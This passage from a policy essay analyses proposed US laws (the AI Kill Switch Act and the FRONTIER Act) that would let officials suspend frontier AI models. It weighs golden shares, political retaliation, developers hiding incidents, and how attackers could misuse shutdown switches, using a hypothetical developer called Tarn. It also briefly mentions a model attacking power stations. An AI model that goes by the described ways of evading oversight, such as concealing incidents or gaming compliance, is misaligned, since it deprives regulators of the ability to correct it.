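Ownership could give the government influence over a developer without a new regulatory power. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, whatever the share is worth. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. That September the company said it would stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but it soon reversed the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned the company that the government would use its veto.

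In that case, the right seems to have changed the company's decision without being formally used. But Lutnick was protecting jobs, so the case also shows how broadly officials may use a veto obtained on national security grounds. A golden share in an AI developer would need the same limits as a step-in right, such as restricting the veto to releases that fail a published test.

With ordinary shares, by contrast, the government's power would depend on the size of its stake. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a 5% stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in leading AI companies. A 5% shareholder cannot normally block a release, but an owner of half the votes could stop the other shareholders from electing a board it opposed, and could learn about dangers from the directors it helped elect.

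A government that owns shares in a developer also loses money when it regulates that developer. Suppose that suspending Tarn's model would prevent $2.5bn of harm, cost the public $2bn and cost Tarn $1.5bn. If the government owned 5% of Tarn, it would lose another $75m, for a total of $2.08bn, and would still gain by acting. If it owned 50%, its share of the loss would be $750m and the total $2.75bn, so it would leave the model running. Tarn's board could make the same calculation and expect no suspension.

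There is evidence that governments treat their own enterprises leniently. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned American power plants and water utilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties. A listed company with a government shareholder differs from a publicly owned utility, but the conflict of interest is similar. A golden share with no right to profits avoids most of that conflict.

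### Political retaliation

Judge Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for public criticism, so developers have good reason to fear that an official would use a suspension against an opponent. Neither bill offers much protection against this within the executive branch. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary consults two officials who serve the same president. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary consults an under secretary for AI security but can overrule them. The commerce secretary must support a finding with a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, and a provisional order does not need an assessment.

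A stronger safeguard would be to require the government's own testers to agree in writing that the danger existed, and to keep officials who negotiate contracts with the company out of the decision. This would add a step at which a justified order could fail. In the earlier example with four stages, each with an 80% chance of success, Tarn's expected loss was $614m. A fifth stage with a 90% chance of success would reduce it to $553m, still above Tarn's $400m gain. If the testers were overworked and had only a 60% chance of acting in time, the expected loss would fall to $369m, and Tarn would release. The testers therefore need enough staff for the safeguard to preserve deterrence.

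### Developers that keep quiet

A power that depends on incident reports gives companies a reason not to make them. Suppose reporting an incident would give Tarn a 50% chance of a restriction costing $400m, so the expected cost is $200m. If Tarn hides the incident for 100 days and is found out, it faces $200m in late-reporting fines as well as the restriction. But if the chance of discovery is only 20%, the expected cost of hiding is $120m, so Tarn keeps quiet.

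Officials could promise to use only the narrowest measure that would contain the danger when a company reported promptly. If that measure cost the company perhaps $100m, the expected cost of reporting would fall to $50m and Tarn would come forward. The AI Kill Switch Act goes a little way towards this by keeping reports confidential and making voluntary disclosure a reason for a smaller fine, but it contains no promise about emergency orders.

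American aviation gives people a clearer incentive to report their own mistakes. Since the 1970s, pilots who report to a NASA-run programme within ten days have generally escaped penalties for unintentional violations, though not for crimes or accidents. The proposed ROOT CAUSE Act has a similar aim. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a new board within CISA that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not enforce rules, and its findings would not make anyone liable. Companies would probably speak more freely to such a board than to the officials who can suspend their models.

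A company that reports a dangerous model, such as one attacking power stations, deserves a lower fine, but officials still have to be able to stop the model.

### Investment and minimum compliance

Investors may put less money into a company whose main product the government can switch off. The thresholds in both bills exempt most small firms from the heaviest duties, although the FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no revenue threshold. Experience so far suggests that large developers can still raise money despite the risk, since Anthropic raised $81.3bn five months after losing Fable 5 for 18 days. But that was a boom year for AI, and investors might be more nervous about a smaller company with one product. Stated time limits and conditions for lifting an order would help such a company by letting its investors estimate the worst case.

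Companies may also do only the minimum that a rule demands, as Glazer and McMillan's monopolist did. A developer could build the shutdown tools that the AI Kill Switch Act lists and spend nothing more on preventing accidents. It might also call a large trial with paying customers "structured testing", so that any accident during the trial would fall outside the act.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because auditors would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate as well as whether the developers had followed them. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Such a broad test is hard to game, but it also leaves companies unsure whether they will pass. Worked examples, like those NIST drafted for march-in rights, would reduce the uncertainty without turning the standard into a checklist.

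### A switch that attackers could use

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims in its title that a compulsory switch is the danger. A sensible version of this worry is that if hospitals and power companies depend on a model, anyone who can trigger its shutdown can disrupt them all at once. Attackers have exploited compulsory access before. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Vodafone's Greek network secretly activated software meant for lawful wiretaps and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

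Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would send an order and the company would carry it out itself, using controls much like those that any hosted service already has. Making those controls faster and more complete adds risk, which a company can reduce by requiring two employees to approve a large shutdown and by confirming through a separate channel that an order is real.

Smaller switches are also less attractive to attackers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that can stop one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. It blocks the passwords and other credentials an agent needs. If the tool performs as MuleSoft claims, an attacker who stole a low-level operator's access could do only limited harm, and officials could stop Tarn's agents at one power company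 without touching the others.

The objection is stronger against controls built into hardware. Axios also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Such chips could help to stop stolen models from running, which no order to Tarn could do. But whoever controlled the licensing system could disable a great many computers, and a fault in the system might disable them by accident.

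### Speed, fairness and the strength of the threat

Some safeguards make the threat stronger. Published criteria reduce r, the chance of intervention against a careful developer. In the earlier example, an r of 10% was enough to make Tarn release early. If clear criteria cut r to 2%, the expected extra loss from an early release would rise from $300m to $420m, and Tarn would wait. Starting with small steps and protecting companies that report also strengthen the threat.

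Time limits on suspensions can curb abuse, but they can also weaken deterrence. If no suspension could last more than 45 days, Tarn might lose only $300m, which is less than its $400m gain, so even certain punishment would not deter it. The FRONTIER Act handles this well by letting the secretary renew an order for as long as the danger lasts, provided officials justify it afresh every 90 days. A developer therefore can't avoid repairing its model by waiting for the deadline.

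Court review slows intervention. If the $5bn of harm from Tarn's model were spread evenly over a year, giving Tarn a five-day hearing before any suspension would let through about $68m of harm. That is worth accepting to avoid a mistaken order that could cost the company $1.5bn. But if attackers did half of the damage in the first week, the same delay would let through about $1.8bn. Officials should therefore hear the developer before acting, unless the danger is fast-moving, in which case the hearing should come afterwards.

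The FRONTIER Act allows both, but it delays court review for too long. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review an order until the secretary made it final, which might take 45 days. The June order lasted 18 days, so an order like it might never reach a judge. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairer because the developer could go to the appeals court immediately. A middle course would borrow from ordinary American court procedure, under which a federal judge can restrain someone without hearing them first, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A suspension could take effect at once and lapse after two weeks unless a judge had reviewed the evidence, in private if necessary.

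Neither bill would compensate a developer for a mistaken suspension, although HM Treasury's model contract gave blameless contractors similar protection. Compensation would make officials more hesitant to order a suspension, especially if the money came from their own department's budget. Congress could reduce this hesitation by paying from a central fund and limiting the payment to income lost while the order was in force.
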